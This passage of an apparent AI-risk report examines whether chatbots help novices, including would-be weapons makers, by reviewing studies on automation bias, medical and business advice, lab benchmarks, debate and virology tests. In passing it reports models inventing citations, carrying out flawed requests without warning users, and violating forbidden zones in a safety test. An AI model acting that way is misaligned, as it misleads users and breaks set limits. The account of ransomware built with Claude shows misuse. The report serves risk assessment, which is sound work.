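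| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience made little difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still gave the correct grade about 45% of the time, compared with about 20% for the inexperienced ones. This is the most direct support so far for premise 3, that novices catch a smaller share of wrong advice than experts do.

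The gap is much narrower than in the 20-step example, which assumed that experts catch 80% of errors and novices 10%. If the model is wrong a fifth of the time and people catch its errors at the radiologists' rates, the more skilled person would finish all 20 steps about 10% of the time and the less skilled person about 3%, a roughly threefold advantage instead of a 23-fold one.

All three groups also gave the wrong grade in nearly a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. As a result, only the very experienced radiologists did about as well as someone who copied every suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

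*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The experiment also does not show how the radiologists would have graded the same 12 images without a suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that inexperienced readers did worse with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Without AI, the inexperienced and the very experienced readers each rated 63% of these scans as normal. With the false AI finding, the inexperienced readers' figure fell to 23%, while the very experienced readers' figure did not change. Each figure is based on only 30 ratings, so the exact values are uncertain.

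Even inexperienced radiologists know far more than novices. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of doctors training in radiology, suggests that training in the exact task protects people from wrong AI advice. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancer cases, but accuracy stayed about the same among trainees who had completed a dedicated period of breast imaging. Part of the difference was due to the early-stage trainees' lack of skill, since they put only 44% of cancers in the right category even when the AI was right.

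Some errors get through because experts who could catch them stop checking. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking experiment. When the AI failed to flag a finding, the share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the images less often and for less time.

### Doctors who knew the model could be wrong

Warning people about AI errors does not seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the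 six recommendations.

Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants could choose whether to use the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took a four-hour course that covered ways to reduce hallucinations. If 20 hours of training did not protect qualified doctors in their own profession, four hours probably did little for beginners. However, the doctors still scored quite well with bad advice, and their trial had no group without medical training, so it can't show how much their expertise helped.

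### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested people with much less knowledge. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

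When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. Using a model made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right course of action, which 43% did overall.

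In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, some 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. One reason was that people often left out details the model needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The model also sometimes misread what the user had written.

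A larger loss came afterwards, when people had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list of relevant conditions. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, which is barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

A model can score 94.9% and still give a lot of wrong advice, because an answer counts as a success if it includes one relevant condition among several. Someone with medical training could discard the others. In one pair of conversations, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

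A few participants found ways to protect themselves from wrong advice. Some steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one appears to have withheld a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it. Others judged the advice by the model's tone, including one who said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The study used models from 2024 and did not include doctors for comparison. The participants also had little reason to try hard, since the illness was imaginary and the researchers paid each person £2.25. Someone with real symptoms, or with a plan they cared about, would probably ask more questions.

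The researchers repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on each scenario did not predict the human results. A developer who used simulated novices to measure weapons uplift could similarly overestimate what real novices would achieve.

### Small businesses in Kenya

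Business owners can act on advice and see how it affects their income. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half received a GPT-4-based assistant they could message on WhatsApp, and the other half a standard business guide.

On average, the assistant made no clear difference. Owners whose businesses had performed above the median before the trial gained about 15% in revenue and profit, while the others lost about 8%. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10%. The gain just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the evidence for the loss is stronger.

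The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. A typical owner received about two dozen suggestions. Weaker performers were more likely to follow generic ones, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can lower profits if they don't bring in enough new customers. Stronger performers picked ideas that suited their business. In an article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers describe an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

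Advice to cut prices would help some businesses, but it was wrong for these owners because it didn't suit their circumstances. Similarly, a sound laboratory procedure can be wrong for a user if it doesn't work with their equipment.

The explanation is less certain than the result. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker performers asking for help with harder problems. Their later analysis found no clear difference in the questions, so they looked instead to how people chose among the answers. Better judgement may not fully explain the difference either, because owners of successful businesses may have had more money to put good ideas into practice. The weaker performers were also not necessarily novices, since experienced owners can have poor sales.

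### Customer support, where beginners gained most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found the opposite pattern in customer support. The study followed 5,172 support agents at a software company while the company introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant change in that rate and a small drop in quality. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

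Two differences from the Kenyan trial could explain most of this contrast. The support assistant was probably right far more often on the questions it answered. Its developer had trained it on the company's own conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It also gave no suggestions on topics where it had too little data. The Kenyan assistant had to answer questions about anything from crop pests to bankruptcy, with no information about each business beyond the owner's messages.

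Support agents could also judge the advice more easily than the Kenyan owners could. A suggestion was usually a sentence or two to send to a customer, and the customer's reply soon showed whether it had worked. Agents handled the same kinds of problem repeatedly, so they could learn which suggestions to trust. The owners had to wait weeks to see a change in sales, and the advice might not have caused it.

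The assistant also read the customer's messages directly, so agents did not have to work out what to ask. That difficulty held back many people in the medical study, who did not know which symptoms to mention.

Agents followed only 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that those who followed the most in their first month later gained close to 25% in productivity, compared with about 10% for those who followed the fewest. This is only a correlation, but it matches the written biology tests, where novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring helps when most of the advice is good, but it can do harm when the good advice is mixed with advice that doesn't fit.

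Even the most skilled agents may have deferred too much to the AI. They followed more of its suggestions over time, although the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that having a ready-made answer may discourage them from writing a better one.

### Malicious software from people who can barely program

Software has produced the clearest real cases of people with little skill using AI to cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. He or she had only basic coding skills but offered the programs to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 each. Anthropic concluded that the criminal could not have built or troubleshot the core parts without Claude.

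The company also found North Korean workers using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies, although they could not write basic code without it. Their employers had interviewed them, were receiving their work, and had reason to check it, which makes this a tougher test of the model's help than a user's own opinion.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account for risk, including how much the model could contribute to the harm. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The paper concluded that people were moving to riskier activities without having to become more skilled. A person's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score.

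These cases show that people with poor judgement of AI advice can still produce working malicious software. They do not show how often such people succeed, because Anthropic sees only the users it catches and hears little about failed attempts. A risk score also measures danger, not success, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

### Why programs are easier to check than experiments

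A program usually runs or fails within seconds or minutes. When it fails, it often produces an error message that points to the line at fault. The programmer can keep a copy of the last working version, change one thing and run it again with almost no effort or expense.

An AI agent can find and fix many of its own mistakes without the user. About 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude Code, a tool that can write code, run it, read the error and try again. Running the code exposes many mistakes, which the model then fixes, so a novice's low detection rate matters only for errors that never cause a visible failure.

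Code can still have plenty of flaws that its users' tests miss. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one program passed every test the human judges wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. Ransomware that works on its developer's computer may fail on a victim's, or have a flaw that lets the victim recover the files. The seller Anthropic described might not have known about such flaws until a buyer complained.

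Feedback in biology is slower and vaguer. A culture may take days or weeks to show a result, and a failed experiment produces no error message to identify the cause, which may be the instructions, the materials, contamination or poor technique. Two attempts with the same procedure can fail for different reasons, and nobody can restore living cells to the state they were in before the mistake.

| Task | When the user sees a result | What a bad result reveals |
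|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | Usually seconds or minutes | Often the part of the program at fault |
| Answering a support customer | Usually within the same chat | That the last reply did not help |
| Joining DNA in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Up to a day after sending a sample | That the product is wrong, but not always why |
| Running a small business | Weeks or months | That sales fell, for any of many reasons |

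Quick feedback alone is not enough for people to catch errors. Many participants in the laboratory trial kept using the wrong pieces of DNA to the end, even though they got results the next day. Two volunteers at Los Alamos passed every daily check but made no detectable protein. In the 20-step example, a clear test after each step nearly removed the expert's advantage, but tests in laboratory biology are rarely both quick and clear.

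### Advice that injures the user

Unsafe advice can be even harder to learn from, because an injury may come late or not at all. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which is poisonous when eaten regularly. Three months later he came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he needed about three weeks of treatment.

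The doctors never saw the man's conversation with the chatbot. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that the context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have read an answer that was correct for a different purpose than his.

His case also shows how badly feedback can fail. The harm built up over months, and the poisoning made him paranoid, which led him to blame someone else. He was not a complete beginner. He had studied nutrition at university, which may have made him trust his own reasoning more. A single case can't show how often chatbots lead people to hurt themselves.

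Laboratories contain many more hazards than kitchens. *LabSafety Bench*, a test by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, measures whether models can recognise them, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios in which a model must identify dangers or predict what could go wrong. None of the 19 models in the published results scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Those models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

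A missed hazard is especially hard for a novice to detect, because there is no false statement to notice. The model's instructions may be correct but leave out a precaution. A trained scientist would often take that precaution out of habit, but a novice would have to know that something was missing.

A procedure with this kind of error can also work several times before it injures anyone, and each success gives the user more reason to trust it. Fast feedback about whether an experiment worked may therefore do nothing to make it safer. No trial has yet measured whether novices with chatbots have more laboratory accidents than novices without them, and the trial by Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus. Such accidents might not make the public safer, since some could harm other people too.

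### What carries over to weapons work

The gap between novices and experts in detecting wrong advice probably carries over to weapons work. It appeared in three radiology experiments with different images and kinds of error, and there is no obvious reason it would be limited to radiology. The experts' failures probably carry over too. A weapons scientist who reads a model's plan in a hurry could miss many of its errors, as very experienced radiologists did. But the scientist can then test the plan, which the radiologists could not do.

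The results from customer support are a poor guide to a whole weapons project. The support assistant learned from many successful conversations by the company's best staff, and a would-be attacker is unlikely to have anything similar. Planning a weapon also involves choosing between approaches and adapting them to the people and equipment available, which is closer to running a business. On narrow, well-documented steps, where a general-purpose model is usually right, novices could still gain the most.

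The malicious software cases apply mainly to work that a computer can check. An AI agent could help a novice write a program to analyse biological data much as it helps a criminal write ransomware. But a design that passes a check on a computer may fail in the laboratory, where feedback is slower and the agent can't simply rerun the experiment. The ransomware seller's case is therefore much better evidence about cyberattacks than about biological attacks.

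An attacker with more time and motivation would probably catch more errors than the participants in these studies did. The medical participants were solving an invented problem for a small payment, and the doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case. An attacker might have months, and could compare several models, read the original research and repeat the easier steps. But an attacker also has fewer people to ask for help. The man with bromide poisoning survived because doctors worked out what he had done, whereas someone working in secret would be reluctant to show a failed experiment to an expert.

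The researchers set the error rates in these studies to produce enough mistakes to study, so the rates do not measure how often current models are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of their cases. The rates at which participants detected these errors may not apply to the mistakes that current models make on their own, which could be rarer but also harder to spot.

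## Does the limit fade as models become more reliable?

When a model makes fewer mistakes, a novice has fewer to miss. If wrong advice was a large part of what held novices back in the 2025 laboratory trial, newer models should help them more. Researchers can check part of this using the trial's chat records, without repeating the trial.

### The 2025 questions, put to newer models

In their re-test, Rodriguez and colleagues compared the advice of mid-2025 and 2026 models on questions that novices asked during the trial. The 2026 models were more accurate and no longer made several of the mistakes that mattered most. In the cloning task, for example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. The notebooks of the 31 participants whose plans could not have worked contain the same two errors.

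The newer models also handled badly written questions much better. This helps novices more than experts, because experts already tend to include the details a model needs. Suppose that in the 20-step example the model gives wrong advice on 5% of an expert's well-written questions and 10% of a novice's poor ones. The expert then succeeds 82% of the time and the novice 15%. If the error rate on the novice's questions also fell to 5%, the novice's success rate would rise to 40%, while the expert's would stay the same.

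The re-test can't show whether a novice given a correct answer would have followed it or carried it out properly. Even with a correct plan, most participants would probably have failed at cloning or producing virus. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude only that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that could help answer this question. METR randomly assigned people Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 for the same programming task, speeding up a script used to train AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A laboratory version could give half of a group of novices a 2025 model and the other half a 2026 one. The difference between the two groups' results would show the overall effect of using a better model, including any harm from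 trusting it too much.

### What models still get wrong in laboratory work

Three benchmarks published between August and November 2026 test skills that laboratory work requires. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, 100 routine tasks built around raw data from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The model has to read images and instrument output, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication DeepTech. The newer model lost about 40% fewer points.

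Benchling, which sells software to biotechnology companies, built a test of whether models can adapt a published procedure to a new experiment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws its 149 tasks from changes that working scientists made to published procedures. A correct answer has to account for how each change affects later steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

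The hardest of the three tests, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), used 20 decisions from drug discovery and genomics projects. (It is separate from LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions in the Scale AI and SecureBio study.) Each AI agent received the records the laboratory had at the time and had to commit to a next step. Biologists checked the tasks, and the researchers graded the answers against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

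| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best score | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBasicsBench | Interpret raw results | 66.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | Not comparable: OpenAI's older model scored 43.8% |
| BenchBench-Protocol | Adapt a published procedure | 59.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 47.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| LabBench | Choose the next step | 40.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | 40.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

A score of 60% does not mean that 40% of a model's everyday advice is wrong. Benchling chose difficult tasks, and Gamow Labs, the company behind LabBench, reworked any that a model solved too easily. Benchling also gave no points when a model refused to answer, and did not test human experts on the same tasks. LabBench treats a laboratory's actual decision as correct, though other decisions may also have been sensible. All three companies have some stake in the results, since OpenAI was testing its own models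 and the other two are looking for customers who want to evaluate or improve AI.

Hallucination rates are a limited measure of wrong advice. Many come from short factual questions or document summaries, so they mostly count invented facts, which a careful novice can often look up. Mistakes in laboratory work are more varied. In one BioBasicsBench task, GPT-6 Astra correctly told apart two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong bacterial colony, which would have ruined the next step.

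Advice can also work better in simulation than in practice. DeepTech reports that, for AI Scientists' Last Exam, researchers connected seven models to two automated laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments, such as mixing solutions to match a target colour. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at finding good recipes in simulation but 16.46 on real equipment. In the hardest mixing task, none of the 54 runs met the strict standard.

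The researchers sometimes introduced a hidden fault in how the equipment measured liquids. Models returned to the target in 12 of the 20 runs in which the fault had a real effect. In one run, Claude noticed that an old recipe now gave a different result, but kept combining data from before and after the change until the final round. Kimi, a Chinese model, also detected the inconsistency but treated it as noise. A novice who left the interpretation to either model would have received plausible advice based on bad data.

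### One fatal error is enough

A model can become more accurate on average and still leave a long task almost as hard to finish as before. Working alone, Claude Mythos Preview left an average of four critical failures out of a possible 18 in Anthropic's procedure-writing trial. If the failures were equally likely and independent, about 1% of such procedures would contain none. Halving the average to two would raise that to 12%. Cutting it to one would raise it to 36%, so a model that had eliminated three-quarters of its critical failures would still leave at least one in nearly two-thirds of its procedures.

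Uneven improvement can help a novice less than even improvement to the same average accuracy. If a model has an independent 5% chance of being wrong on each of 20 steps, someone who checks nothing has a 36% chance of completing them all. If the model is always right on 19 steps and always wrong on the last, its average accuracy is still 95%, but that person never succeeds.

LabBench suggests that models' mistakes cluster in this way. The five agents passed 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. None passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment to run first. Benchling's models were also weaker on tasks that required an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach.

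Agents from different companies tended to fail the same LabBench criteria. Every agent failed the same 182 of the 406, or 45%. If their failures had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 15%. A novice who asks a second model to check the first may therefore get the same mistake back and become more confident in it.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps only users who can recognise the best answer. Benchling ran each task ten times and calculated the score of a user who always picked the best attempt. With Claude Opus 5, that user would score about 75%, while one who picked at random would score 59%. Being able to pick the best answer therefore adds about 16 percentage points on these tasks, even with the strongest model tested.

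More capable models have appeared since these tests, but high general ability does not guarantee that a whole piece of work is sound. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Because errors cluster, the limit could also fade suddenly. If one decision blocks every novice, better advice on the other steps helps little until a model gets that decision right. Many participants in the 2025 trial, but not all, failed at choosing the pieces of DNA, and the 2026 models can get that choice right. Novices who use these models might succeed much more often, or they might get stuck on another step.

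### Are the remaining errors harder to see?

Some early mistakes were obvious to anyone, such as the imaginary red button in the Los Alamos pilot. The mistakes that Benchling found in 2026 are much less obvious. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, by Benchling's president, Singhal, describes answers that sound sensible but miss how experiments behave, such as treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't. Singhal also found that models overlooked small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

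Other errors are a matter of degree. In a BioBasicsBench counting task, GPT-6 Astra missed some bacterial colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies. The two mistakes partly cancelled out, leaving a total about 12% too high. A user would have to recount the colonies to notice the error, which is the work they had hoped to avoid.

An answer can mislead without containing a false statement. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert molecular biologist graded several models' reviews of research on a laboratory technique. Claude Opus 5 got 75%. Its facts were mostly right, but it missed inconsistencies in one of its sources. A novice who checked every fact against that source would have found nothing wrong. This was one question and one grader, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

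None of these examples proves that errors in general have become harder to spot, since nobody compared how often the same users caught mistakes by old and new models. It is plausible, though, because users and developers notice obvious errors first and can report and fix them more easily.

Who benefits from a better model depends on which errors developers fix. Suppose that 20 in every 100 pieces of advice are wrong. Experts catch 16 of them, novices catch only two of those 16, and nobody catches the other four. The table shows the chance of completing 20 steps after developers fix different errors.

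| Errors that developers fix | Wrong advice left, per 100 | Novice's chance of success | Expert's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.9% | 44% |
| The two that both catch | 18 | 1.9% | 44% |
| All 16 that experts catch | 4 | 44% | 44% |
| The four that nobody catches | 16 | 4.9% | 100% |

Fixing only the errors that even a novice would notice makes a model more accurate, but it doesn't make novices or experts more successful. Novices catch up with experts if the model stops making every error an expert would catch, while experts only save time.

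The improvements known so far seem closest to that third case. Someone trained in cloning would probably have rejected many of the faulty plans that models produced in 2025, so 2026 models that avoid those mistakes should help novices more than trained people. Trained people may also be able to catch many of the mistakes left in LabBench, since the laboratory's own scientists reached a different decision from the same records.

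Expertise also helped in another way in LabBench. Reilly and colleagues picked five key decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to evidence GPT-6 Astra already had. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right, and its average score on those tasks rose from 33% to 64%. In one case, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. The added sentence said to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from something that was merely present.

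The hints contained no new biology, so the model already had the knowledge it needed. A trained scientist might give such hints without realizing it. But the people who wrote these hints knew the answers and ran each revised task only once, so a working scientist would probably do less well. The scientist's advantage would also shrink if models got better at directing their own attention.

### When people stop checking

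A more reliable model may also make its users less careful. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch for rare faults, which people do badly. That person must also take over when something goes wrong, although their skills have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most investment in training their operators.

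Researchers call the loss of attention *automation complacency*. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. People who only have to watch the automated system usually notice its failures. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

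A novice in a laboratory may have competing tasks, such as handling unfamiliar equipment and keeping track of time while reading a model's instructions. Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies differently to novices, because they have no skill to lose but may never acquire any. In the 2025 trial, participants with chatbots came to think less of the chatbots over eight weeks, presumably because the chatbots kept failing to help them. A model that was right nearly every time would give users little reason to become suspicious and few chances to practise finding errors.

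Two studies of recent AI tools fit this account. The customer-support agents followed more of their assistant's suggestions over time, and the mammogram readers in the eye-tracking experiment caught only slightly more than half as many findings when the AI had failed to flag them. Neither study varied the AI's reliability, so they show that people become less vigilant when given AI advice, but not how much further their vigilance drops as the advice improves.

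### Do fewer errors outweigh less checking?

For novices, gains in model reliability should nearly always outweigh the loss from checking less, because people who catch few errors lose little by no longer looking for them. The chance that a step fails is e(1 − d), where e is the share of advice that is wrong and d is the detection rate. If a user stops checking altogether, the detection rate falls to zero, but the user still fails less often as long as errors have become more than 1/(1 − d) times rarer, where d is the detection rate before the user stopped checking.

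| User | Errors caught before | How many times rarer errors must become |
|---|---|---|
| Novice in the 20-step example | 10% | 1.1 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 1.2 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 45% | 1.8 |
| Expert in the 20-step example | 80% | 5 |

If a model's error rate falls from 20% to 5% and a novice responds by accepting all its advice, their chance of completing 20 steps rises from 1.9% to 36%. An expert who does the same falls from 44% to 36%, so complacency closes the gap between novices and experts partly by making experts worse.

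Experts probably wouldn't stop checking completely. If their detection rate halved, roughly as the mammogram readers' did, the better model would raise their chance of success from 44% to 54%. If they kept checking as carefully as before, it would rise to 82%.

Becoming somewhat less vigilant may even help novices. Once a model is very reliable, they lose more by rejecting correct advice than by missing errors, provided the model is as reliable on their task as it has been on others.

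This reasoning fails if the errors that disappear are ones the user would have caught anyway. A novice who then becomes careless could do worse with the better model, though only slightly. It also fails if the model is always wrong about one essential step, because improvement on other steps can't make up for that error. A user who has seen 19 good answers will be slow to suspect that the twentieth is wrong.

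Complacency would do the most damage if it led novices to stop testing their results. Suppose a novice's model is wrong 20% of the time, but the novice runs a reliable test after every step and repeats any step that fails. They would need about 24 single-step attempts to finish the task. A novice whose model is wrong only 5% of the time, but who skips those tests and checks only the final result, would need about 50, roughly twice as many despite the better advice.

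A model that is more skilled at a task is not always safer to follow. AI Scientists' Last Exam included a simulated test in which models had to reach a target without entering zones that the researchers had told them to avoid. No model passed the full test. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 at finding good recipes in simulation but only 24.98 on safety. The test measured whether models obeyed limits and did not involve novices, but someone who judged Astra's safety by its recipes would have greatly overestimated it.

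## Can AI help novices check advice and fix failures?

A novice who can't judge a model's advice can ask an AI model to judge it. If that works well, the novice's low detection rate matters much less. To recover from an error, a novice has to notice, locate and repair it, and different kinds of AI help replace different steps.

| What the novice does | What the AI could replace | How it can fail |
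|---|---|---|
| Compares answers from several models | Noticing | The models share a mistake |
| Asks a model to criticise a plan | Noticing, locating and sometimes repairing | The model agrees with the user, or objects to correct steps |
| Checks advice against sources | Noticing, mainly of invented facts | The source is genuine but describes different conditions |
| Sends photographs or results | Locating | The novice leaves out what matters |
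| Has an agent run and test computational steps | All three, for errors that its tests catch | The tests pass but the result is wrong |

### Second opinions and criticism

Comparing answers exposes errors that vary from one answer to the next. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantities in separate sessions, so a novice who asked twice would have had reason to doubt them. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 kept arriving at the same design however people worded the request. If that design had a flaw, asking again would probably not reveal it. Models from other companies are a better second opinion, but agents from different companies often failed the same criteria in LabBench.

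Sources help with a narrower set of errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Mythos 5 still invented citations and data, so a novice would have to check that the sources exist.

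Criticism could help more, because a good reviewer points to the fault and suggests a correction. In the 20-step example with a fifth of the advice wrong, the novice misses nine of every ten errors. If an AI reviewer finds half of the missed errors and gives the right correction each time, the novice's chance of success rises from 1.9% to 15%, and the expert's from 44% to 67%. The value of criticism to a novice also depends heavily on how often the reviewer objects to something that was right.

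If the reviewer also objects to a tenth of the correct advice, the novice receives nine good objections and eight bad ones for every 100 pieces of advice, and cannot tell them apart. A novice who accepts them all fixes nine wrong instructions but spoils eight correct ones, and succeeds only 2.4% of the time. An expert who can dismiss the bad objections still succeeds 67% of the time. Users therefore need judgement to benefit from an AI reviewer with many false alarms, almost as much as they did to use the original advice.

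Models also don't always point out problems they can detect. External testers told Anthropic that Mythos 5 often detected scientific flaws in a request but carried it out anyway, without recommending that the user reconsider. A novice who asked for objections might have got a useful answer. But the model also recovered poorly when testers pointed out its errors, so finding a flaw did not reliably lead to a fix.

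### When debate helps people who lack the facts

Researchers have tested a more structured form of criticism, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person with less information decides between them. In the best-known experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a story they had not read. The debaters had the text and could quote from it, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

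This is a large improvement for people who could not have checked the answers themselves. But one debater always defended the right answer, and the story's text determined which answer was right. A novice in a laboratory may have neither advantage. Two models criticising a laboratory plan may both miss the real problem, and no text can show what will happen in that particular laboratory.

Debate also depends on the models continuing to disagree. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), models that discussed their answers sometimes became less accurate, because they gave up right answers after reading another model's faulty reasoning. Khan and colleagues avoided this by assigning each debater a side. A novice could do the same, but would then hear a persuasive case against every instruction, including the correct ones.

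### The Virology Capabilities Test

Someone whose experiment has failed knows that something is wrong and mainly needs help finding and fixing the fault. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025, is the most widely cited measure of whether models can give that help in virology. According to SecureBio, which developed it, the test has 322 questions on the fundamental, visual and tacit knowledge needed for practical laboratory work. It focuses on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

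Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although they could use the internet and the questions matched their own specialities. The all-or-nothing marking explains more of this low score than the images do. Experts scored no higher on the text-only questions, averaging 21.1%, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Who took the test | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on average | Published 2025 | 22.1% |
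| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. The GPT-5.6 figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and the Mythos 5.1 figure comes from Anthropic, which ran the test itself. Small differences between models mean little, since Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% when Anthropic updated its version of the test.

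These scores show that models contain a great deal of knowledge about why virology experiments fail. They are weaker evidence that models can help novices, because each question includes a competent description of the situation and a list of possible answers. A novice would have to write the description and would not have the list.

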